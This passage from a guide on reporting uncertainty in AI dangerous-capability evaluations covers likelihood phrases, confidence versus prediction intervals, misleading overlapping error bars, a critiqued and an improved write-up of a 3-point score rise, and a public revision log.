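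Readers also need an explanation of what the width of a range means. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width, with no significant effect on how uncertain the number seemed to readers. Few readers will see why an interval of −0.8 to +6.8 points matters, so an evaluator should add that it includes both no change and a rise large enough to need stronger safeguards.

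These experiments measured trust, mostly among the British public, and don't show whether officials make better decisions when they see a range. But they do remove the most common excuse for leaving the range out, which is that it would reduce trust.

### What does "very unlikely" mean?

People differ widely in how they understand words such as "likely", according to research that van der Bles and colleagues review. ODNI deals with this by assigning each phrase a fixed range:

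| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

A fixed scale helps analysts use words consistently, but readers who have never seen it will still apply their own meanings. The ranges can also be too wide for a decision. In the running example, the board should act if the chance of a material rise is above 10%, which is in the middle of the range for "very unlikely". The phrase alone would be correct at both 6% and 15%, but the board should wait at 6% and act at 15%. Writing "very unlikely (about 15%)" avoids the problem.

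Research that van der Bles and colleagues cite found that people's prior beliefs about climate change and gun laws affected how they interpreted a numerical range. Similarly, a reader who already thinks AI is dangerous may focus on the top of an interval, while a sceptic may focus on the bottom. Stating the probability of a material rise may help, since readers then don't have to infer it from the interval.

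ODNI also forbids analysts to combine a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. A likelihood concerns an event, while confidence concerns the evidence behind the judgement. For example, an evaluator could write: "The chance of a material rise is about 15%. We have low confidence in this figure because it depends heavily on assumptions about earlier updates."

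### Error bars that exaggerate an effect

An interval can also mislead readers about the size of an effect. A confidence interval shows where an average probably lies, while a prediction interval shows where a single new outcome will probably fall. With enough data, the confidence interval becomes very narrow, but the prediction interval stays wide because individual outcomes still vary.

*How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) reports two experiments. In the first, people who saw 95% confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and would pay more for the treatment, compared with people who saw 95% prediction intervals. In the second, which included other charts, rescaling the axis reduced the errors, but prediction intervals and animated charts reduced them more.

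Suppose two versions of a coding agent each complete 1,000 tasks. The old version takes an average of 60 minutes per task and the new one 57, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes for both. The confidence intervals extend only 1.2 minutes either side of the averages, so a chart of them would show two separate bars and could mislead readers into thinking the new version is reliably faster. But if we pick a task at random from each version's records, the new version is faster only 54% of the time. Prediction intervals, which extend about 39 minutes either side, would make this obvious.

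Expertise doesn't seem to protect readers from confusing the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes. In *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues ran three randomised experiments and found that even experts make this mistake. A safety board that includes scientists therefore needs the same help as anyone else.

A prediction interval is not useful for a single question that a model gets right or wrong. The nearest equivalent is the number of questions gained and lost. In the running example, the new version gained 55 questions and lost 40, so it is far from uniformly better. Readers could not tell this from the 3-point rise or its interval.

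A chart's design can also draw attention away from the uncertainty. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) tested four kinds of uncertainty chart, each with and without a mark for the average. Adding the mark slightly biased people's estimates and decisions. The researchers warn that readers may judge an effect by the visual distance between averages. On a bar chart whose axis starts at 60%, for instance, the bar for 65% is two and a half times as tall as the bar for 62%.

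Animated charts show one possible outcome after another, so viewers see how often the result would differ. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2018) found them useful for people without statistical training. A written report can do something similar with counts. If every size of change was equally likely before the test, about 1 of 20 possible true values in the running example is a fall, 16 are rises of up to 5 points and 3 are larger rises.

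### Overlapping intervals

The usual chart of the running example would show the two scores with separate 95% intervals, 57.7% to 66.3% for the old version and 60.8% to 69.2% for the new one. Because the intervals overlap, many readers would conclude that the versions don't differ. *Overlap but Significant* (2025) describes this confusion after a talk about a randomised trial, when someone in the audience asked how the treatment's effect could be significant if the error bars overlapped.

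It can be significant because the bars separate only when the gap is larger than both margins of error added together:

gap needed to separate the bars = 1.96 × (2.17 + 2.13) = 8.4 points

Adding the margins assumes that both scores are wrong by a large amount and in opposite directions, which rarely happens. The luck in two independent scores partly cancels, and a paired comparison removes more of it:

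gap needed for a significant difference = 1.96 × 1.94 = 3.8 points

Any observed rise between 3.8 and 8.4 points would be significant even if the error bars overlapped. A board that waited for the bars to separate would miss a true 5-point rise about 96% of the time.

The AAIMES Network relies on overlapping confidence intervals to conclude that the difference is not significant in its example of two models that answer 83 and 87 of 100 questions correctly. That conclusion is right, since the sign test would give a probability of 12.5% even if the second model gained four questions and lost none. But with the same percentages on 1,000 questions, the intervals would still overlap, at about 80.7% to 85.3% and 84.9% to 89.1%, yet the interval for the difference would be +0.9 to +7.1 points, which excludes zero even without pairing.

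A better chart shows the difference itself, as a single point with its interval, and marks both zero and the board's threshold of 5 points:

| | Chart of two scores | Chart of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Running example (55 gained, 40 lost) | 62% (57.7 to 66.3) and 65% (60.8 to 69.2) | +3 points (−0.8 to +6.8) |
| Same scores, but 20 gained and 5 lost | 62% (57.7 to 66.3) and 65% (60.8 to 69.2) | +3 points (+1.1 to +4.9) |
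| Can readers see whether zero is plausible? | No | Yes |
| Can readers see whether a material rise is plausible? | No | Yes |

Only the second chart differs between the two cases. The caption should still give both scores, since a rise from 2% to 5% may call for a different response than a rise from 62% to 65%.

### The running example, written up twice

Here is a misleading report of the result:

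> The updated model scored 65% on the hazardous-skills test, a relative increase of nearly 5%. However, the two versions' error bars overlap, and the difference is not statistically significant. This confirms that the update has not made the model more dangerous and that existing safeguards are still sufficient. Readers should interpret these results with caution.

The numbers are all correct, but "nearly 5%" invites a false comparison with the board's threshold of 5 points, and "confirms" treats a failure to detect a rise as proof that there was none. The last sentence doesn't explain what readers should be cautious about.

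A better version is longer, but still under 100 words:

> The new version answered 65% of 500 questions correctly, up from 62%, a rise of 3 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to +6.8). The chance of a material rise, above 5 points, is about 15% if every size of change was equally likely beforehand, and under 1% if such updates rarely change the score. This test misses a true 5-point rise 27% of the time. The questions, harness and scoring did not change. The board previously judged the existing safeguards sufficient but no longer does, because the 15% estimate exceeds its 10% threshold for action.

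The board has to decide before the test which of the two probabilities it will use. Otherwise, it could pick whichever one suits it. A sceptical board would instead end the statement with "The board still judges the existing safeguards sufficient, because past updates of this kind have seldom changed the score." Readers could then disagree with the board's assumption about past updates without disputing the test.

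### A revision log

A single statement can't show how a result changed over time, so an evaluator should also keep a public log. This one continues the running example with invented dates and results:

| Date | Kind of change | Rise over the old version | Cause | Chance of a material rise | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Version change | +3.0 points (−0.8 to +6.8) | The developer updated the model | 15% | Changed: strengthen safeguards |
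| 22 June | Revision | +3.5 points (−0.3 to +7.3) | The evaluator removed ten questions with wrong answer keys and rescored both versions | 22% | Unchanged: still above 10% |
| 3 August | New data | +1.9 points (−0.8 to +4.6) | The evaluator tested both versions on 500 new questions and pooled the results | 1% | Changed: lift the extra safeguards, since the chance is below 4% |

The June correction left 490 questions, with 54 gains and 37 losses, and the August test added 48 gains and 46 losses. All three estimates of the rise are for the same two versions, so the drop in the estimate from 3.5 to 1.9 points doesn't mean that the new version became less capable. A reader might easily draw that conclusion without the column for the kind of change.

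The log keeps old figures after they are replaced, so anyone who relied on one can find out what happened to it. After enough entries, the evaluator can also calculate how large its revisions usually are. The evaluator should also notify people who used an old figure in a decision, because few of them will check the log unprompted. METR's first figure for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, continued to circulate after METR corrected it. Linking each published figure to its log entry would let later writers easily check whether it is still current.
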